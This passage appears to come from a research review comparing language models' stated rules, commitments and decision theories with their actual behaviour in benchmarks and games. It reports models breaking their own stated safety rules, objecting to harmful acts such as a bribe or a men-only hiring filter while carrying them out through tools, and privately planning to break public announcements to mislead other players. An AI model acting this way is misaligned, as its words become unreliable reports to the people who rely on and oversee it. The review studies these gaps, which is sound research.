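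The scores for each rule type are close to refusal rates and barely test whether a model complies when its stated exception applies. Almost all the prompts that affected the scores, and all 14,072 recorded mismatches, came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that offer no excuse. The audit counts refusal as the correct response to these requests under all three types of rule. GPT-4.1's higher score for adaptive rules therefore means that it refused more often in the categories where it had stated such rules. It doesn't show that people should trust its adaptive rules more than its strict ones.

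Most of those prompts were also unusual, as SORRY-Bench has 450 plain requests and 9,000 variations, including misspelt, dialect and translated versions. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the plain requests and 23% of the variations, DeepSeek 66% and 14%, Llama 56% and 19%, and o4-mini 94% and 75%. Someone who wrote in ordinary English would see a much smaller gap between a model's stated rules and its behaviour than the scores suggest. Another weakness is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the tested models, although Mittal describes it as external to them. However, GPT-4o agreed with 86.7% of the judge's classifications, and with 95.6% of its classifications of DeepSeek's own rules.

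A model may also break rules that its maker wrote for it. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted testable rules from documents that included OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications, and tested each rule with four prompts of increasing pressure. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that OpenAI's specification places on it, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of theirs. The main judge was itself a Claude model. Changing the judge moved a model's overall compliance score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not change the ranking of the models. These results show whether models behave as their makers asked, but a model could fail that test and still describe its own behaviour correctly.

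### Principles, confidence and commitments

Gu and colleagues measured how far models' answers to general questions differed from their choices in concrete scenarios. They asked each of 23 general questions in ten paraphrases, recorded how often the model favoured a given principle, and took the absolute difference between that rate and the rate in the related scenarios. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions of reciprocity, the closest to the trust game, it was 62 points for GPT-4.1 and 29 for Gemini. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it chose sides in the scenarios.

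Some of those points are noise. If a model's true rate were 50% in both settings and each estimate rested on ten answers, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 18 points. Some scenarios also test something other than the principle. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When asked why a colleague who contributes less wants equal bonuses, it chose greed, but when it was the one contributing less, it chose the difficulty of measuring performance. These answers are self-serving, but in neither case did the model decide how anyone should be paid.

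A stated probability also implies a rule for acting. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the market price implies 45%. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were about 366 open questions on a forecasting site, and then asked them to bet at the market's odds. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

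The models could mostly bet correctly. Given a fair coin and a market price of 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. But the betting prompt showed the market price and told the model to form its own estimate first, so some bets that contradicted the model's earlier estimate may have matched a new one. The choice of side is also an unreliable measure of consistency when the model's estimate is close to the market price. If a model estimates 47% in one session and 44% in another, its estimate has hardly changed, but with the market at 45% it should switch sides.

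Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they held on to confident answers more often than to doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that higher confidence always went with holding firm more often, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when the measure was the probability the model gave to calling its answer true, and 0.59 when it was how often the model repeated the answer over 100 attempts.

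Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether models keep a commitment they made earlier in the same conversation. They gave GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash workplace rules from 12 regulated fields and asked how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Each model then chose what to do in a specific case and answered a challenge to its choice. Another model rated the strength of each stated commitment from 1 to 5. Every run scored 4 or 5, but after the challenge GLM broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%.

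Every run passed the commitment test, so the test could not distinguish between models or detect a change within one model. In the main condition, the prompt included a character description and memories of resisting pressure. Without them, Gemma still professed strong commitment every time but broke the policy in about 9% of runs. Some violations may also have been mistakes about what the policy required, rather than cases of giving in to pressure.

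*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) compared models' words and actions within the same session. The researchers gave 30 models 21 ordinary software tools and harmful workplace requests, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. In 16,822 cases, a model used a tool in a way that could change something. A judge model found that 8.57% of these combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. In one, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. When the researchers replayed the tool calls in a simulated company, 69% of the cases with a refusal or objection changed the company's records or settings.

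The share was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and zero for several models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never made such a call, so they have no rate. The judge was also unreliable on this label. When checked against one human rater on 83 Portuguese cases, it was right about only two thirds of the cases it flagged. Correcting for its errors gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a range of 4.9% to 24.1%.

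### Why the gaps are not on one scale

| Study | Size of the gap | Measured as | What the model had stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 36 to 37 points | Difference between two rates | Which of two principles it favours |
| Mittal | 20% to 76% | Share of prompts, averaged over categories | Its safety rule |
| Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues | 21% or more | Share of bets | A probability |
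| Kang and colleagues | 2.9% to 6.2% | Share of runs | A strong commitment to policy |
| Bonás and colleagues | 8.57% | Share of tool calls that could change something | A refusal or objection to the act itself |

The table omits the trust-game correlations because a correlation can't be converted into a share of broken rules. The percentages in the table have different denominators. Bonás and colleagues' 8.57% is about 1,440 cases, which make up 9.0% of the harmful actions but only 0.7% of all 194,368 completed trials, because in most trials the model did nothing harmful. A model that rarely acts harmfully can even get a worse figure than one that often does. If it acts harmfully only ten times and objects in five of those cases, its rate is 50%.

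The gap expected by chance also varies. A model that bet at random would pick the wrong side half the time, so 21% is well below chance. Kang and colleagues' commitments have no such baseline, and scores range from zero for a model that never breaks the policy to 100% for one that always does.

Llama 3.3 70B broke its absolute safety rules on 79% of prompts, while GLM-5.3-Flash broke its commitment in 6.2% of runs. These figures for strict rules look the most comparable, but any of several differences could explain the gap. GLM had the policy in its instructions and its own promise in the conversation, and Llama had neither. The models are also about two years apart, and most of Llama's prompts were rewordings of a kind known to weaken refusals.

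### Rules with unstated exceptions

People rarely list every exception to a rule. Someone who says "I keep my promises" may miss a lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital, and few would call that a contradiction. If models state rules the same way, a choice that breaks a stated rule might fall under an exception the model didn't mention.

In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when that would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two. The researchers count this as a switch of principle, from saving the most lives to not harming bystanders. But the model had only agreed to trade one life for five, so refusing to trade two for five doesn't contradict what it said. Its explanation is harder to defend, because it objected that swerving would harm people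 who were otherwise safe, and that was also true of the one pedestrian it had been willing to hit.

A yes-or-no question can also hide exceptions that a model would otherwise have mentioned. Some models in *Mind the Gap* mostly answered "depends" when they could. Forcing them to choose yes or no turns that view into an unqualified rule, which they can then appear to break in the next scenario.

The objection is much weaker against Mittal's audit, which asked models directly for exceptions and counted a rule as absolute only if the model named none. Llama's unstated exceptions would also have to cover 79% of prompts, which is too many to call them exceptions. Much of the compliance followed changes in spelling, dialect or language. A rule such as "I refuse unless the request is misspelt" would fit the data, but it isn't a plausible policy.

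A disagreement about what the category covers is more plausible. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse "religious proselytizing", but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment. That policy may have been about coercive recruitment rather than ordinary posts. Mittal confirmed by hand that the prompts fitted their category labels, but didn't ask the models whether they agreed. An experimenter could show the model the request in a fresh session and ask whether its rule applies. If it answers yes but still writes the post when asked, its behaviour clearly contradicts its rule.

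Commitments that allowed exceptions could account for most of the gap between stated policy and behaviour in Kang and colleagues' results. On their scale, a 5 means that rules are non-negotiable and a 4 means that exceptions are rare. GLM's average of 4.90 implies that about 10% of its runs scored 4, more than the 6.2% that broke the policy. DeepSeek's average of 4.94 implies 6%, against 5.5% that broke it. Only Gemma had more runs that broke the policy (2.9%) than runs that scored 4 (2%), so some of its violations must have followed an absolute commitment. It is unknown whether the runs that allowed exceptions were the ones that broke the policy. If violations were unrelated to the wording of the commitment, about nine in ten of GLM's would have followed an absolute one.

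Bonás and colleagues' cases differ in the same way. When a model says "I won't do this" while doing it, its statement leaves no room for an exception, because it is about that very act. Saying "this is illegal" and doing it anyway is different, because the model has objected but hasn't promised anything. The 8.57% figure includes both kinds of case. The judge also read the text at the end of the session, after any tool calls, so some of the refusals may have come after the act.

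A model that breaks its stated rule may be following an unstated exception rather than contradicting itself, but the exception still misleads anyone who relied on the rule. A genuine exception should depend on something in the situation, so experimenters can test for one. If a model breaks its rule in two of five runs of an identical prompt, nothing in the prompt can explain why those two runs differ from the other three. If it breaks the rule in all five runs of some prompts and in no runs of the others, an experimenter can guess the exception from half of the prompts and check the guess on the rest.

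## Do models act on the decision theory they profess?

A decision theory is a general account of how to choose, so a model that professes one has stated the broadest policy it could, with little room for unstated exceptions. The three best-known theories disagree about games in which the other player is a copy of the model or can predict it. They also disagree about whether a player should make the same choice before a game as during it, so a model whose two choices differ can violate one theory while doing what another recommends.

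### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two copies of one model play a prisoner's dilemma in separate sessions with identical prompts.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best result. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines this as the act with the highest expected utility if an outside intervention had set it. A player's choice in one session doesn't affect the other session, so the copy cooperates with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating earns 2*p* − 1 on average and defecting earns 2*p*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

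Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility given that the player does it, which counts what the act reveals as well as what it causes. If the copy makes the same choice with probability *m*, cooperating earns 2*m* − 1 and defecting earns 2 − 2*m*, so cooperating is better when *m* is above 75%. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, two defectors get $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. With those payoffs, cooperating is better when *m* is above 50.05%.

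Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. Both copies run the same procedure, so each gets 1 if the procedure cooperates and 0 if it defects. The theory therefore recommends cooperating.

Two copies of a language model have the same probability of cooperating, but sampling can still lead them to choose differently. A 2026 post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, works out what a model that follows evidential decision theory should do as a result. If the model thinks it either always or never cooperates, its own choice reveals the copy's, so it should cooperate. If it has already measured its rate of cooperating, its choice reveals nothing new about the copy's, so it should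 defect. If it thinks every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, it should expect the copy to cooperate two thirds of the time if it cooperates itself and one third if it defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so it should defect. A model that professes evidential decision theory and defects against its copy may therefore be consistent, depending on what it believes about its own rate of cooperating.

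### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in a desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will give the traveller a lift only if the driver expects the traveller to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine in town and hand it over. Both are selfish, and nothing enforces the payment.

In the desert, a causal theorist will promise to pay if a promise might help. Once in town, they keep the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. A selfish second player in the trust game would likewise announce "return" and then keep. An evidential theorist who can see the town also keeps the money, because paying would tell them nothing more about the rescue.

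A functional decision theorist pays. The driver's forecast and the choice in town both depend on the traveller's decision procedure, so the traveller compares a procedure that pays with one that refuses. Suppose the driver forecasts correctly with probability *a* and the traveller values survival at $1,000,000. A procedure that pays is worth *a* × $999,000 after the $1,000 payment, and one that refuses is worth (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. Paying is better if *a* is above about 50.03%, and this is still true after the traveller reaches town.

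| Theory | Binding answer that the driver reads | Promise in the desert | Choice in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pay | "I will pay" | Keep |
| Evidential | Pay | "I will pay" | Keep |
| Functional | Pay | "I will pay" | Pay |

In Parfit's hitchhiker, even a causal decision theorist commits to paying when the driver reads a binding answer, because that answer causes the rescue. Only the model's choice once it reaches town can therefore distinguish the theories, not what it says in advance. A model that says it will pay and then keeps the money is acting as a selfish causal theorist should, but if it professes functional decision theory, it has contradicted itself.

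Functional decision theory recommends generosity only in some situations. In the small trust game, a selfish second player who follows it returns the money if the first player predicted the choice accurately enough, but keeps the money if the first player is a program that always sends, because the program would have sent anyway. Such a program is convenient for most comparisons of advance and live answers, but it would make a model that consistently follows functional decision theory look like one that follows causal decision theory.

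### What models profess

The Kimi post asked models which decision theory they think is correct and told them to pick one overall favourite. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 of 100 samples, which implies a true rate above about 97% for that wording of the question. Fable often added that it prefers the wider family of similar theories.

The answer is a view about philosophy, though, and not quite a stated policy, since nobody asked the models how they decide and a person can think a theory correct without following it. One reader of the post suggested that models say what they expect the user to want to hear, since people who bring up a niche theory tend to favour it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying network with Fable 5, as unusually sceptical of its own self-reports and prone to ask for them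 to be checked against evidence of its internal states. That description comes from a welfare assessment, but the same caution seems reasonable here.

The models' unanimity doesn't reflect agreement among experts either. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts 57 years of debate on Newcomb's problem without a consensus. In that problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a second box holding $1,000. A causal theorist takes both boxes, while evidential and functional theorists take only the closed one. Neal defends taking both, and argues that causal decision theory is also right about the prisoner's dilemma.

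The standard test of models' views on decision theory is DTBench, which Caspar Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reports its results, the benchmark has 407 questions with correct answers, which test whether a model understands decision theory problems, and 130 about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to causal decision theory.

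DTBench mostly distinguishes causal decision theory from its rivals and provides little evidence about which rival a model prefers. Emery Cooper reviewed the attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully choose the evidential answer. Evidential and functional theory give the same answer on 13 of the 17 questions without a confound. One of the confounded questions asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her program will make an AI agent act more like a causal theorist than an evidential one. Opus said no every time, which counts as a causal answer but could just mean that Opus doesn't consider the warning part of the assistant's job.

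### What models do when the other player is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models behaved in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, as a score from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices per model at each score.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
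| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of choices when the score is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the switch. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these assumed the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in the copy game above, cooperating then earns more than defecting once the score passes 50%. A few assumed the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75%. The observed switching points fit a mixture of these two assumptions.

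A separate judge model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The models' own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. At high scores, up to 96% of the reasoning contained "superrationality", the argument that players who reason alike will choose alike. This looks more like evidential or functional reasoning than kindness.

Other results fit that interpretation badly. Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how anyone will play. None of the three theories gives a reason to act on such a score, but Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the score as noise, yet they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt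 said only that a score existed but was unavailable. The mere mention of similarity seems to account for part of the cooperation.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the only model in both studies. It cooperated fully at high similarity in the game, and when it rejected causal theory in the other study, it mostly favoured functional decision theory or a close relative. The two results agree, but the game described a similar player and the theory question did not, and each score comes from only ten samples. GPT 5.4 mini's constant defection and GPT-5.6 Sol's unanimous choice of functional decision theory are not evidence of inconsistency, because these are different models. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 was among the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested. Kundu and colleagues did ask five of their models, including GPT 5.4 mini, about Newcomb-like problems, but they used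 the answers to calculate how similar the models were to one another, not to establish which theory each one favoured.

### Training the behaviour moved the theory

The Kimi researchers also changed a model's behaviour and checked whether the decision theory it professed changed too. They used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. The stories included rival market stalls, fishing boats and haiku writers. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

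The reward rule worked as follows:

1. Kimi answered the same prompt 16 times.
2. Each answer received its average payoff against the other 15.
3. The researchers subtracted the group's average from each answer's score.
4. Training made answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group average is 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. With these payoffs, a defector beats a cooperator by 17/15 of a point however many answers cooperate. Training changes nothing if all 16 answers make the same choice, but otherwise it pushes the model towards everyone defecting and earning 0, although everyone would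 earn 1 if all cooperated.

The rule compares answers from one model at one moment, so the copies' behaviour stays fixed while the act varies, as in a causal theorist's comparison. A reader commenting on a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explained that sampling randomises the act, so the act is linked to the rest of the world only through its effects. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had already proved a related result for a class of learning algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. If these algorithms explore enough, the only policies they can settle on in such settings are those typical of causal decision theory. One of the researchers pointed out in a reply to readers that rewarding a team for its total score would instead reinforce mutual cooperation.

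Training converged after 70 steps. Over 1,000 samples, Kimi then named causal decision theory as its favourite 3.4 times as often as before training. Its earlier share must have been below 30%, since the later share can't exceed 100%. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and only 2 moved the other way, a net change in about 32% of the answers that had been purely evidential. Each question seems to have been asked only once, so some of these changes are noise, but noise wouldn't produce such a lopsided split. Of the 24 answers, only 3 were to prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 were to questions involving a predictor and 3 were to abstract questions.

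Training moved Kimi's professed decision theory less than it should have moved its behaviour. One benchmark question mentions that most users of LessWrong, an internet forum, would take one box, and asks whether Kimi agrees more with evidential or causal theory. Kimi chose causal theory 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% after. Its view also depended on the wording. In 18 of 20 samples after training, up from none before, it said that cooperating with a twin was irrational. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no in all 20 samples, and its reasoning often argued that cooperation was rational.

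The experiment shows that rewarding a one-shot choice can shift the theory a model endorses, even though no reward depended on the theory. It doesn't show that Kimi observed its new habit and reported it. Training reinforced whole answers, including the reasoning that led to defection, and that reasoning often contained the standard causal argument. Kimi may have become more likely to write that argument in any context.

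The set-up also exaggerates the effect of ordinary training, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed it to produce the effect with few resources. Half of the prompts raised the prize for a lone defector from 2 to 10. Two copies that cooperate at rate *q* then earn an average of 9*q* − 8*q*² each, which is highest when *q* is about 56%. Even a follower of functional decision theory would sometimes defect in those games, so some of the behaviour that training reinforced was consistent with the theory Kimi had favoured.

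### The missing test

Searches found no study in which a language model plays Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker step by step. DTBench has no dimension for problems like the hitchhiker, and one of its developers wrote in a comment on the Kimi post that adding one isn't a priority. Kundu and colleagues leave games with several moves to future work. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol profess a decision theory, but there are no published results on whether they pay the driver once they reach town, so their stated theory can't be compared with that choice.

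With human players, it is hard to find a driver who can forecast the traveller's choice. When the traveller is a model, the experimenter can forecast its choice by running it, as another reader of the post observed. A program could put the choice in town to the model in 50 fresh sessions and offer the lift only if the model paid in most of them. A model that never pays would never reach town, so the program would have to err in, say, one game in ten, and the prompt would have to state this error rate. A functional theorist should still pay at that accuracy.

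Payment alone would be weak evidence that a model follows functional decision theory, because a model trained to be honest may pay just to keep its promise. The experimenter could add a version in which the driver asks for no promise and relies only on a forecast of whether the model will pay. A functional decision theorist would pay in both versions. A model that pays only after promising is keeping its word, as a causal decision theorist who values honesty would.

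## Why does behaviour depart from the stated policy?

A model that breaks its stated rule may do so deliberately, or because it fails to turn the rule into a choice. It may also be copying its own earlier moves, or mistaking the situation for something else, such as a puzzle. Any of these could explain why a model that claims it always returns the money in a trust game does so in only 60% of runs. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time, and only some of them require a step-by-step interaction. The stated rule may also not reflect any knowledge the model has of itself, in which case it was never the model's policy.

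### Planned departures

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether models already intend to break their word when they give it. Five copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every copy first wrote a private plan that included the action it intended to take. The copies then announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each copy saw all the announcements and chose its action in private. The researchers counted a broken announcement as planned if the copy had announced a different action from the one in its private plan.

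One of the games shows why a player might plan to depart from its stated policy. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives its diner $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so the diner gains by switching whatever the others order. Yet after paying, each diner is $3 better off if all five order cheap dishes and only $2 better off if all order expensive ones. A selfish diner might therefore announce "cheap" to encourage the others to order cheap dishes, then order the expensive one.

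The table shows the percentage of announcements that each model broke, followed in brackets by the percentage of those breaks that it had planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Fishing in a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
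| Volunteering to bear a cost for the group | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Paying into a shared fund | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Working on a project that is only as good as its laziest member's effort | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

In the three cases where a model broke nearly all its announcements, it had planned almost every break. Over all 18 combinations of model and game, these figures imply that the models broke 49% of their announcements and had planned 79% of the breaks. Models broke their announcements 90% of the time when their plans differed from what they had announced, compared with 17% when the two agreed.

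When GPT-5.2 broke its word in the volunteering game, it had rarely planned to. A player who doesn't volunteer in this game gets 1 if somebody else does and loses 5 if nobody does. If a player announces that it will volunteer and then reads that another player will too, it can gain by changing its mind. That change would fit a rule such as "I volunteer only if nobody else does", so an unplanned break isn't necessarily inconsistent.

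Some features of the experiment may make the planning look more deliberate than it was. The prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two can differ. The final prompt then repeated the private plan, so a model may have followed the plan because it had just read it. An experimenter could check this by leaving the plan out of the final prompt, or by inserting one that the model didn't write. Not all the planned breaks were selfish. Llama usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and its five copies earned almost the full $3 each.

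Models also broke their announcements less often over time. Averaged over the 18 combinations, they broke 70% in the first round and 44% in the tenth. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, whose rate rose from 10% to 33%. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. Its average payoff stayed at about $2 throughout, which means that it kept ordering the expensive dish and changed its announcements to match.

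*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a one-shot companion study, removed the planning stage. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the same six games once. The researchers assigned each model an announcement, told it what the others had announced and asked for its private choice. The models broke 56.6% of these announcements. A judge model then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a scale from no mention of the announcement to open discussion of the strategy. For most of the models, most of the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

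Indifference may explain much of the 56.6% rate of broken announcements. If each possible announcement came up equally often, a player who ignored its own would break it half the time in the three two-option games and five sixths of the time in the three six-option games, or 67% on average. The models weren't choosing at random, though, since they broke 73% of announcements when they could gain without hurting the group and 38% when they could gain at the group's expense. They seem to have looked for the best action and given the announcement little weight. A model can't have planned to break a promise that somebody else wrote for it, so its actions can differ from its words without any plan.

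A planned departure also needs somebody to mislead. In these games, an announcement could change what the other players did, but in Mittal's audit of safety rules, the model described its rule in a separate conversation with no other player to influence. Planning is therefore a better explanation for broken announcements than for Llama 3.3 70B's failure to follow its absolute safety rules on 79% of prompts. An experimenter could test for planning by telling the model, truthfully, that nobody will see its statement before the game ends. If the model states a false rule to mislead, the gap between its statement and its behaviour should shrink.

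### Knowing without acting

A model may have everything it needs to follow its rule and still not use it. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example. GPT-4 played ten rounds of a game with a program that alternated between two options. Both players got nothing if their choices differed. If they matched, one option gave GPT-4 10 points and the program 7, and the other reversed this. GPT-4 always chose the option that gave it 10 points, so it matched the program in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Alternating in step with the program would have earned it 85.

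When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it watched the same game as an outsider. It could therefore have chosen better by using its own predictions. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 alternated from the fifth round on.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for unused knowledge inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained probes on each model's internal activity to recover facts the model had to infer, such as an opponent's habits or hidden card. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same questions. The exception was guessing a secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the internal activity.

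Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in a simple two-option game if it had always chosen the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's habits. This strategy would have beaten the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered 34% of the distance between choosing at random and playing perfectly. To test whether the estimates affect the models' choices, the researchers altered the models' internal activity so that it represented a different opponent. The choices moved in the matching direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

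These results don't prove that the models held correct beliefs and ignored them. In this game, a simple predictor using only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe, because the best estimate of the opponent's habits is close to a count of its past moves. The models had that information, but they may never have formed the estimate that the probe extracted from it. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't consistently improve their payoffs, so lack of access to the estimate wasn't the only problem.

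Some of the lost payoff had nothing to do with beliefs. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. This preference followed the letter even when the researchers changed the order of the options. The prompt also told the models to reply with only one letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between stated beliefs and choices nearly disappeared with two options but returned with three.

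When models reason in writing, they usually act on the conclusion they reach. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro play poker and write their decision on a separate line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.3%, 1.8% and 0.0% of cases respectively. Wang also tried a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". It flagged contradictions in 22% to 33% of cases, because the models mention several options before settling on one and the program often picked the wrong one. Some of the larger gaps reported between reasoning and action may be errors of this kind.

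In Wang's experiment, the failures came earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion. In a separate run, Haiku wrote down its chance of winning, the pot odds, its rule and its decision. Pot odds are the amount needed to match the bet, as a share of the pot once that amount is added, so matching the bet makes money on average if the chance of winning is higher than the pot odds. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 25%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning was more than five points above the pot odds, which made the threshold 30%. It judged 42% to be "not significantly above" that threshold and matched the bet instead of raising.

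Haiku's decision differed from the reference choice in about 39% of 791 decisions. Of the errors Wang could classify, 65% came from misapplying a correctly stated rule to plausible estimates, 19% came from a bad estimate of the chance of winning, and 16% were borderline. In 97% of the misapplications, the rule called for a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. Its estimated chance of winning was well above the threshold, by 22 points on average.

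When nearly all of a model's errors go in the same direction, it looks like the model is following a second, unstated policy. If Haiku had only struggled to compare numbers, it would also have raised too often. Its caution may even have been good judgement, since raising whenever the odds are slightly favourable is a crude way to play poker. Wang also found that putting the rule in the prompt didn't help, but the test was flawed because a model could follow the prompt and still lose marks. The prompt allowed models to "call or raise" when their chance of winning was higher than the pot odds, while the scoring required a raise unless the two were within five points of each other.

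A model can also settle on a choice long before it commits to one in its written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points while it reasoned about moves in a small maze, and made it choose at once. Its preferred move stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the model later committed to a move in its text, its preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier.

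The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and these changes rarely came from correcting a mistake about the maze. The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings, such as whether a wall blocked its way. Only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move coincided with one of these answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all its answers stayed correct. A maze has no other player, so this shows how one small model reaches a decision, not how it treats an opponent.

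The second half of the reasoning may therefore mostly justify a choice the model has already made, but the text still affects the choice. Okcu and colleagues took partial reasoning from one decision and inserted it after the description of a different one. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the inserted reasoning had originally led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the second decision. This strengthens the suspicion that the private plans in *When Agents Lie* influenced the final choices because the models had just read them.

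Following a rule over many moves adds another difficulty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, showed models a record of a rock-paper-scissors match in which a player might choose each move according to the opponent's previous one. The models had to identify the players' strategies and continue the match for 1,000 rounds. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models the correct history before each move, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect later ones. The table shows how often the models then chose the right move, which random guesses would do a third of the time.

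| Model | Cases where the model had identified the player | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning version | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
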